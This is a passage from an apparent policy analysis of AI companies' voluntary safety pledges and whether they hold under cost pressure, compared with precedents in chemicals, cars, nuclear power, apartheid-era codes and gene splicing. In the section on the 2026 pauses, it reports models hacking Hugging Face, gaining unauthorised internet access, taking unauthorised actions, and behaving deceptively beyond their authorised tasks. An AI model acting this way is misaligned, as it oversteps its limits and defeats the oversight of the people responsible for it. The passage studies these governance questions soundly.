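Under the current policy, crossing the threshold calls for more security research, closer monitoring of AI development inside the company, further tests of the models' behaviour and, in some cases, an outside review of the risk report, but not a pause. The old policy had a similar threshold, at which Anthropic was supposed to have security capable of stopping a foreign government. So Anthropic dropped its most expensive promise less than nine months before it might have had to keep it. The definitions have changed since then, and the old escape clause might well have excused the company, because its rivals were close behind. Still, the timing fits how conditional commitments work, since their expected cost rises as the condition gets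 closer, and rewriting the promise cost Anthropic less than the alternatives.

### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the following four years. The promise looked unusually easy to check because it contained a number, but it included no schedule, so OpenAI could have spread the compute evenly or provided most of it in the fourth year.

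The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it applied only to compute that OpenAI had already secured. The team's share would shrink as the company acquired more. If OpenAI's total compute increased tenfold, the promised fifth would amount to 2% of the new total.

Compute soon became scarce. ChatGPT was growing quickly, and any processor that OpenAI's Superalignment team used was unavailable for products or new models. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and had never come close to providing the 20% it had pledged.

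OpenAI could say that the four years weren't over and that other teams were continuing the work. But it has never published figures showing whether it kept the promise. Nobody could sue over it, and outsiders learned of the problem only because staff talked. The departures embarrassed OpenAI and deprived it of some respected researchers, but that evidently did it less harm than giving up scarce processors while competing with other AI companies would have.

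### Google and weapons

In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter objecting to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that included a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

Google's promise may have cost it a major contract that same year. It withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might have lost anyway.

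Google removed the promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Their argument is serious because, if democracies will need AI to defend themselves, a developer that refuses to help may leave the work to less capable or less careful firms.

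Keeping the promise had also become more expensive for Google, because the Pentagon was spending more on AI and competitors had begun to take military work. Google also had less to fear from its employees if it broke the promise. It had made the promise because they were angry and hard to replace, but by 2024 it was confident enough to fire dozens of people who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. In July 2025 Google was one of four AI companies to receive Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. It had openly withdrawn the promise before signing, so nobody could easily accuse it of deception.

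### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic received one of the same contracts, and Claude became the first frontier model that the US government authorised for its classified networks, according to Fudan University. The company prohibited two military uses of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow every lawful use of its models. The Pentagon's best argument is that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how the armed forces operate within the law. A commander who relies on a model also needs to know that the company behind it won't object mid-mission. Anthropic answered that today's models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law didn't yet account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

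The Pentagon threatened to cancel the contract and declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms that might help a foreign adversary sabotage American systems. Anthropic refused, and the government carried out both threats. In court filings in March, the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that the government's actions put hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk, and possibly several billion if customers interpreted the designation broadly. Even the lower estimate exceeded the value of the contract, though Anthropic had a strong incentive to present a high figure because it was asking for urgent relief and had to show that it faced serious harm.

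The government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

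This is the clearest case so far of an AI company suffering for keeping a promise, though it is harder to say how much the promise itself influenced the company's decision. Anthropic could have rewritten its usage rules, as it had just rewritten the RSP, and no court would have punished it. Its leaders probably believed in the two limits and would have resisted the demand even if they had never published them. But publishing them made it harder to give way. By the deadline the dispute was front-page news, and customers, staff and competitors would all have seen Anthropic back down under threat.

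Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same week that it refused the Pentagon. The two promises differed in what Anthropic stood to lose by breaking or keeping them. The limits on military use were specific, so everyone would have noticed if Anthropic had abandoned them, whereas experts could argue for months about whether a model had crossed a threshold in the RSP. Losing the Pentagon's business also left Anthropic free to keep building frontier models, which a long pause would have prevented, and the company considers its place among the leading developers essential to its mission. When it went public in November, it raised $81 billion even though the appeals court's ruling still stood against it.

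### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 both followed security incidents. The first, in August, came after its models hacked Hugging Face. The second, from 20 September to 1 October, began after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

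Anthropic also stopped some of its work that summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after three incidents, and briefly suspended its own tests. It stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks.

Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the open letter in which both companies had endorsed the option to slow down. Roon, a popular commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, asked on X whether this was a success for the letter, and suggested that next time companies should act before anything went wrong. That suggestion weakens the case for crediting the letter, because it implies that the companies paused only after something had gone wrong. The letter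 may have made it easier to announce a pause, but the incidents explain the timing much better. A company whose models have just broken out of a test has to find the cause before it can safely continue, and it also has lawsuits and regulators to worry about.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework promised safeguards during development, as well as before release, once a model reached the highest level of danger. This may have helped staff who wanted to stop the work by giving them a rule to cite. But OpenAI would have had to do something similar without the framework, so the promise probably added little to the cost of the pauses.

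OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, is slightly better evidence of restraint because the company acted before release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive than OpenAI wanted and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The news came out on 28 September, the day before OpenAI signed the White House accord, which contains no promise to withhold a model. OpenAI had also made the more demanding Seoul commitment not to deploy a model whose severe risks it couldn't control, but nothing it has said publicly suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra came close to that threshold. OpenAI seems to have applied an internal standard, and it had a commercial reason to do so, since business customers don't want an agent that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions.

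### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's latest delay is the most interesting of these cases because the company says no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes principles for a law on frontier AI and describes steps the company has already taken towards them. One step was to postpone the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. The company wanted at least six more weeks to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits what people intend.

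Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees off teams that make models more capable and onto alignment and related problems, Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, though customers can still use the existing ones.

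Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now holds back roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

But the delay may have hurt Anthropic less than it would have at another time. OpenAI had lost several weeks to its own problems that autumn, so Anthropic could slow down without falling as far behind. Anthropic's shares also rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A share price can move for many reasons in one day, but a rise that large would be unlikely if investors widely feared that the delay would do lasting damage.

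Outsiders also can't see what Anthropic would otherwise have done in those weeks. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now spend its time and compute on the later stages, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably expose it. Employees could do that, and perhaps METR could too. Amodei had promised in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has since let METR's staff in. Neither METR nor any other outsider has yet published an account of the original schedule.

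The RSP doesn't seem to have required the delay, although Anthropic had announced only weeks earlier that it had met the threshold for automated research. The policy calls for a delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic must have a clear lead, which Amodei's description of the race seems to rule out. In the second, it must have strong evidence that competitors are handling the same risks well, and he didn't claim to have any. He wrote that the company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard, which sounds like a new judgement rather than the application of an old rule.

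Anthropic also held a model back before it had published its RSP. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei said the company had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the new technology was. This supports the idea that Anthropic's leaders sometimes slow down because they think it is right, whether or not they have promised to. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the record less favorably in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, saying that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by pressures outsiders can't see.

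The old promise may still have had some influence. Staff spent years planning for models that would be too dangerous to train without better security, and they could keep thinking that way even after Anthropic deleted the promise. One of the laws Amodei now proposes would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. It would bind everyone to something close to what Anthropic promised to do alone in 2023.

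Anthropic has so far stopped for weeks, whereas Karnofsky thought that meeting the security standard in its old promise could mean stopping for years. Amodei says the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied in January. By then its competitors may be training their next models, and each further week of delay would cost Anthropic more than each of the first six did.

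## What earlier industry pledges show

AI companies have made shared safety pledges only since 2023 and have rarely had to keep an expensive one for long. Other industries have made such pledges for decades, but two of the most prominent comparisons in the AI debate come from finance, where companies have much less choice about complying.

### Brokers and bank examiners

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a US body that would test frontier models before release. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he argued that progress was outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology and that testing had to keep up. He modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, licenses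 securities professionals and is funded by its members' fees. AI companies would likewise pay most of the new body's costs, so that it could hire good engineers and afford the compute for large tests.

Under the watchdog proposal from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis hoped to have the watchdog running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Within days the White House was reportedly reviewing a plan based on the same template, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. By September the leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint standards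 body, Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

Only the second stage of Hassabis's plan would work like FINRA. Federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA, which can fine firms and bar people from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it and can overturn its decisions. In the voluntary stage of the plan, a developer could decline to take part and still sell its model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei prefers to compare his proposed agency to the Federal Aviation Administration, and that it would have the legal power from the start to block a model's release.

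Amodei has also compared outside evaluators to the supervisors that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic repeated the comparison in October, when it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look 'under the hood' with employee-level access") (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it did this because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work and wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

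Anthropic made an important concession in the new terms by giving up the right to block METR's reports. It had that right over an earlier review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but didn't use it. However, Anthropic can still withhold a great deal. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could give their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

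Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. Federal bank examiners don't need a bank's permission, because the law entitles them to its records. Their agency can also fine the bank, order it to change its practices and remove its executives. METR can publish its findings, complain about redactions, or leave. METR does tell the public more than bank examiners do, since examiners' reports are confidential.

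Regulators also have to use their legal powers. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its own supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that finance and aviation had repeatedly shown the limits of outside assessments. She wants companies to be required to fix any problems the assessors find. OpenAI has backed a House bill that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators, which would at least prevent companies from removing them.

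Older pledges with less law behind them are a closer match for what AI companies have promised so far.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish between companies. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, observes that associations impose them on members only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. According to the trade journalist Nick Basta, some argue that after Bhopal the chemical industry had to act fast "to head off an avalanche of regulation".

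In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made the Responsible Care programme a condition of membership. It consisted of ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that the codes specified management practices rather than results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose by how much. It could redesign a production process or just use less paper in its offices, so the added cost was largely up to each company.

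Members assessed their own progress every year and submitted a report signed by their chief executive. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never expelled anyone. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other.

To find out whether the programme reduced pollution, King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their emissions. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of those firms, 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with others of its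 kind:

> Relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size, sector and year

Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than similar companies to begin with, and they improved more slowly than non-members. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by almost half over the period, but improvement sped up after 1990 only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards non-members. It may also have been a "smoke screen" for members, because outsiders could no longer easily tell careful members from careless ones.

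King and Lenox found no significant effect in either direction in a second analysis, which depended on the few firms that joined or left during the period. They were therefore more confident that the programme hadn't helped than that it had caused harm. They also warned that members might have looked dirtier only because they reported emissions more carefully.

Another difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If those that expected trouble cutting pollution were keener to sign up, perhaps for advice or for cover, they would have lagged behind even without the programme. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but didn't directly affect the plant being studied. For example, if local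 pressure forced Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership would become cheaper for Dow as a whole, but that pressure wouldn't clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana. They could use such differences to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership cancelled out nearly four years of progress. The method assumes that a company such as Dow doesn't use what it learned at a plant in New Jersey to clean up one in Louisiana. If it does, the bias would probably make members look cleaner than they are. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a working-paper version with fewer plants, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*,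 most of the estimates showed no clear effect on pollution relative to a plant's size, and a few showed air pollution rising by 7% to 9%.

Both studies describe the programme before it had independent checks. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry answered such criticism by pointing out that it had since replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with third-party verification. Andrew King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes tend to have impartial checks and some outside force, such as campaigners or the threat of regulation, to discipline members.

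AI companies share the chemical industry's main reason for making pledges. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that when an industry fails to regulate itself, the harm often falls on the whole industry, and the company at fault bears only part of it. AI developers also set their own targets in their safety frameworks, much as chemical companies did. There are only about half a dozen leading American developers, so a careless one would be easier to notice. AI pledges are harder to check, however, because AI companies have no measure of danger equivalent to the emissions, in pounds, that a law required every large chemical plant to report. Researchers used those reports to expose the chemical companies' failures. AI products also change far faster than chemical plants do.

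### The carmakers' promise

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that new cars its members sold in the EU would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. Anyone could check whether they met this target. Japanese and Korean makers promised the same for 2009. The Commission accepted the offer instead of proposing a law, but made clear it would propose one if the industry fell short.

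The companies met their interim target for 2003. Much of this progress came from diesel engines, which use less fuel than petrol engines and which many governments taxed lightly. Diesel's share of new cars rose from less than a quarter in 1995 to about half by 2007. Since many drivers would have switched anyway, the promise probably added little to the carmakers' costs in those years. Further cuts required more expensive technology or smaller cars, which usually earn carmakers less than large ones. Progress slowed, and the average new car sold in the EU in 2008 still emitted about 154 grams.

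The promise applied to the industry's average, and no company had a binding share. If a carmaker with 10% of the market spent enough to cut its own average by 10 grams, the industry's average would fall by only 1 gram, and its rivals would get most of the credit. If it did nothing, hardly anyone would notice. Carmakers could also blame their customers, who wanted heavier and more powerful cars.

No company paid a fine for missing the target, but the Commission announced in 2007 that it would regulate them all, and the EU adopted binding limits in 2009. New cars had to average 130 grams, a limit phased in from 2012 to 2015. Each manufacturer got its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and had to pay for every gram above it: €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. At those rates, missing a target by 14 grams would cost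 €1,090 per car, or more than €1 billion for a company that sold a million cars a year.

The average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early, but that was in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that helped expose Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions, found that the gap between official figures and real driving grew from less than 10% in 2001 to about 40% in the mid-2010s. Carmakers had learned to do well in the test, and AI developers could do the same with a fixed set of safety tests. This is why Hassabis wants his standards body to develop its own tests and keep them secret from the companies.

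This case resembles AI in the number of firms and the intensity of competition. About a dozen rivals made a promise that would eventually hurt profits, kept the part that cost little and missed the rest. Unlike AI companies, they had ten years, a fairly stable technology and one agreed number, which governments could calculate from their registration records. Even so, binding law took about eleven years to replace the promise, whereas a frontier model is out of date within months.

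### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. That December the American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every utility with a nuclear plant joined. They promised to aim for higher standards than the law required and to let experts from other utilities assess how far they fell short.

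Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant. They watch operators at work, examine the equipment and maintenance records, and interview staff. The plant gets a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. INPO keeps its reports from the public, which encourages staff to speak openly, but the industry's chief executives learn how their companies compare at a closed annual meeting. There, an executive with a poor grade faces peers whose own plants could close if his has an accident.

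A poor INPO grade can raise a utility's insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities jointly own, covers damage to their plants and considers the grades when it sets premiums. It also requires INPO membership. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires every plant to carry this kind of insurance, so a utility that left INPO would struggle to keep its reactors running.

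The NRC also has its own inspectors at every plant and can order any reactor to shut down. King and Lenox quote the political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the main study of INPO, as calling the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO has twice shown its private assessments to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's plans for reform weren't good enough, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

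Nuclear plants went from producing less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 to almost 90% in 2000, largely because they broke down less often and finished repairs faster. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC tightened its rules in the same period. But in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had caught in time.

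INPO is the most encouraging of these precedents for AI. The nuclear and AI industries both consist of a few large organisations, use technology that outsiders struggle to judge, and could suffer as a whole from one company's accident. But the utilities could afford safety improvements much more easily than AI companies can. Most had local monopolies, so they didn't lose business to less careful utilities, and state regulators generally let them recover reasonable costs from their customers. A plant that runs without breakdowns also earns more, so some of the improvements paid for themselves.

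The utilities could also let each other's engineers into their plants without giving away much of value. Elon Musk proposed a similar arrangement in September 2026, in which AI companies would test each other's models, but those companies guard their methods from one another. Reactors also change slowly enough to be inspected every two years, whereas AI inspectors would have to be present almost constantly. No US regulator can close a frontier developer the way the NRC can close a plant, and no law makes a developer buy insurance that depends on its safety record.

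### The Sullivan Principles

Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, was the first Black member of General Motors' board. In 1977 he persuaded twelve American companies with operations in South Africa, including GM, Ford and IBM, to sign six principles for treating their workers fairly under apartheid. The companies agreed to desegregate their workplaces, pay equally for equal work, train Black employees and promote them into management. They also agreed to improve workers' lives outside the job, for instance through housing and schools. Sullivan later added that companies should press for an end to the apartheid laws. More than 150 companies had signed by the mid-1980s.

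The consulting firm Arthur D. Little graded the signatories every year, mainly from questionnaires the companies filled in. Signatories paid for training, schools and higher wages, but these were small sums for multinationals that typically did only a tiny share of their business in South Africa. A bad grade could cost more, because many American universities, cities and pension funds sold their shares in companies that scored poorly or refused to sign. In 1986, Congress overrode President Reagan's veto to pass a sanctions law, which also required American companies with more than 25 employees in South Africa to follow a similar code.

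By then Sullivan was losing faith in his own programme. In 1985 he had given South Africa two years to abolish apartheid. When the deadline passed in June 1987, he urged American companies to leave and the US government to cut off trade. He didn't think the companies had broken their promises. Many had desegregated their factories and promoted Black staff, and he was proud of that. But signatories employed only around 1% of Black South African workers, and Black South Africans still couldn't vote in national elections or live where they wanted. Critics had argued for years that a good grade gave a company an excuse to stay, pay taxes to the government and sell it goods.

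AI companies could end up in the same position, each doing all the testing it promised and earning good grades from evaluators while the race between them became more dangerous. Sullivan said in advance what would count as failure and set a date for judging it, but none of the three shared AI pledges defines failure or sets such a date. Compliance was also fairly easy to check in South Africa, since anyone who visited a canteen could see whether it was segregated. The largest difference is the profit at stake. GM and IBM could lose little profit by selling their South African businesses, as both arranged to do in 1986, but a frontier developer that left the frontier would be giving up its main business.

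### The pause on gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, and some worried that this could accidentally create dangerous new germs. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

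As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. About 140 scientists then met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with precautions that became stricter as the risk increased. Riskier work would require sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. This conditional commitment delayed some experiments until someone had bred such bacteria, which took longer than expected.

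Biologists gave up little by pausing some gene-splicing experiments. The pause lasted about seven months and covered only a few experiments, so they could work on something else. Few laboratories had the skills to break it. No company was selling a product made by gene splicing, and Genentech, the first well-known company in the field, wasn't founded until 1976. Scientists who waited were less likely to lose a discovery to a rival because their rivals were waiting too. Most scientists also depended on public money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar precautions into formal guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw a grant from anyone who ignored them. Several bills in Congress would have extended the rules to private companies, but none became law.

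Compliance got harder once researchers were competing for valuable results. In 1977 the journal *Science* reported that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH hadn't yet certified. The team was racing a Harvard group to isolate the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value. The researchers said they had destroyed the material when they realised the problem, then repeated the work with an approved carrier.

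The biologists' pause resembles the AI case mostly in how it began, with a small group of experts who saw a possible danger before the public did and asked each other to wait. But the biologists could say exactly which experiments to avoid, whereas AI companies still disagree about which capabilities should stop a training run. An AI company that paused for seven months would also keep paying for its staff and processors while customers moved to newer models. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted about two weeks each, and Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks. The biologists could loosen their rules from the late 1970s, as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safer than they had feared. AI developers can't count on the same outcome, because each new model is more capable than the ones they have already tested.

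| Promise | Added cost | Who checked | Cost of a breach | Role of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1989: follow codes on safety and pollution | Up to each company | The companies themselves, until the early 2000s | Almost none | The industry wanted to head off regulation |
| European carmakers, 1998: average of 140 g of CO2 per km by 2008 | Low at first, then rising | Governments, from registration data | No fine, but a binding law for all | The Commission threatened a law, and the EU adopted one in 2009 |
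| INPO, 1979: exceed legal safety standards | Substantial, but customers paid much of it | Engineers from INPO and other utilities | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possible closure | The regulator could close any plant |
| Sullivan Principles, 1977: treat workers in South Africa fairly | Small for a multinational | A consulting firm, mainly from company questionnaires | Investors sold their shares | Congress required a similar code in 1986 |
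| Gene-splicing pause, 1974: put off two kinds of experiment | A few months' delay | Other scientists, informally | Loss of reputation, and of grants after 1976 | Funding rules in 1976, but no federal statute |

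## The case for and against relying on voluntary pledges

The most successful of the earlier pledges were backed by a regulator or a public funder, and AI companies in the United States mostly have neither. People who disagree about whether to rely on AI pledges are often comparing them with different alternatives. A promise to test models is better than no testing, if the company keeps it. It usually seems worse than a well-written law with inspectors and fines, but Congress hasn't passed one, and a badly written law could do more harm than good.

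### Arguments for pledges

The simplest argument for pledges is about time.

Frontier models change within months, while laws take years to write and bring into force. A company can adopt a safeguard as soon as its managers agree to it, so pledges can reduce risks that a law would address too late.

The Seoul pledge gives this some support. It set the February 2025 summit as the deadline for safety frameworks. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from that summit, lists the frameworks that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 had just released. California's law requiring such frameworks took effect 11 months later.

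Companies can sign a pledge quickly and still be slow to act on it. The 2023 White House pledge set no deadlines, and 17 months later the average signatory met only about half of Wang and colleagues' indicators. Within days of the signing, Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, had asked for target dates, arguing that companies under competitive pressure would otherwise have little reason to put openness first. Supporters can reply that pledges should therefore include deadlines, as the Seoul pledge did, and that there is no need to wait for a law.

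Pledges can also serve as trials for later laws.

Voluntary pledges can lead to better laws. Lawmakers can't easily predict which safety rules will work for a new technology, but companies that try a practice voluntarily find out whether it works.

Wildeford gives the example of aviation, where airlines agreed on safety practices through industry associations long before regulators made them compulsory. AI safety frameworks have followed a similar path, from Anthropic's policy to the Seoul pledge and then to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice. California's lawmakers cited the companies' commitments, but for the RAISE Act and the EU code, the resemblance suggests influence and doesn't prove it. Trying out rules voluntarily also exposes mistakes while they are easy to correct. Anthropic could lengthen its three-month testing interval itself, which would have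 been much harder if the interval had been set by statute.

But companies choose what to try, so lawmakers may end up with rules that the companies are already comfortable with. SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework, as the Seoul pledge did. Wildeford answers that lawmakers can add requirements nobody volunteered for. California did some of this by requiring developers to report serious incidents and by setting fines.

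A third argument is that safeguards spread.

One company's pledge can improve the behaviour of others. Companies notice the safeguards their competitors advertise, because customers and staff may come to expect them. A public pledge also shows competitors what the safeguard involves and that a company can adopt it and stay in business.

Eleven companies published safety frameworks after Anthropic did, but many had promised to at Seoul, so Anthropic's example may have mattered little to them. Stelling and colleagues gave most frameworks low scores, which suggests that companies can copy the form without the substance. Companies can also copy a retreat, as Williams and Freund feared they would when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The argument therefore works best for cheap safeguards, such as rewards for outsiders who report flaws, because a company has much less reason to copy a rival's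 decision to slow down.

The last argument concerns lawsuits.

A company is negligent if it causes harm by failing to take reasonable care. When deciding how much care is reasonable, courts look at what similar companies do, so a safeguard that becomes common through pledges can matter in court even for companies that never promised it.

Wildeford takes this from *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung. The paper discusses cases such as a carelessly developed model that creates a destructive computer worm and a company that doesn't take reasonable steps to prevent misuse.

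An industry's habits can also protect careless companies, because a developer sued for skipping a precaution can argue that no other developer takes it. American courts don't have to accept this defense. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats without working radios had lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

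A negligence lawsuit usually comes after the damage, however, and the victim has to show that the missing safeguard caused it. In a catastrophe, the company could never pay for the harm. Negligence law is therefore more useful against moderate harms from AI than against the extreme ones that frontier pledges mainly address.

### Two companies in a race

Critics' best-known argument is about competition.

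Holding back to keep a pledge costs a company money and takes time, and a company that holds back alone falls behind competitors that don't. Each company is therefore tempted to break its pledge, even if all of them would prefer that everyone kept theirs.

Voluntary pledges face a collective action problem, in which all companies would gain if all held back, but each loses by holding back alone. A two-company game with invented numbers shows how this works. Holding back lowers a company's payoff by 2. If both hold back, each also gets a safety benefit worth 3, for a net gain of 1. If only one holds back, it loses 2, while its rival gains 4 by racing. If both race, neither gains nor loses.

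| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and only 1 by holding back. If B races, A gets 0 by racing and loses 2 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 0, although each would have gotten 1 if both had held back.

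Suppose the two companies first promise each other to hold back. If breaking the promise costs nothing, every number in the table stays the same, and so does the outcome. A penalty for breaking the promise can change this. Racing against a rival that holds back pays 3 more than holding back does (4 instead of 1), so the promise holds if:

> Penalty for breaking the promise > 4 − 1 = 3

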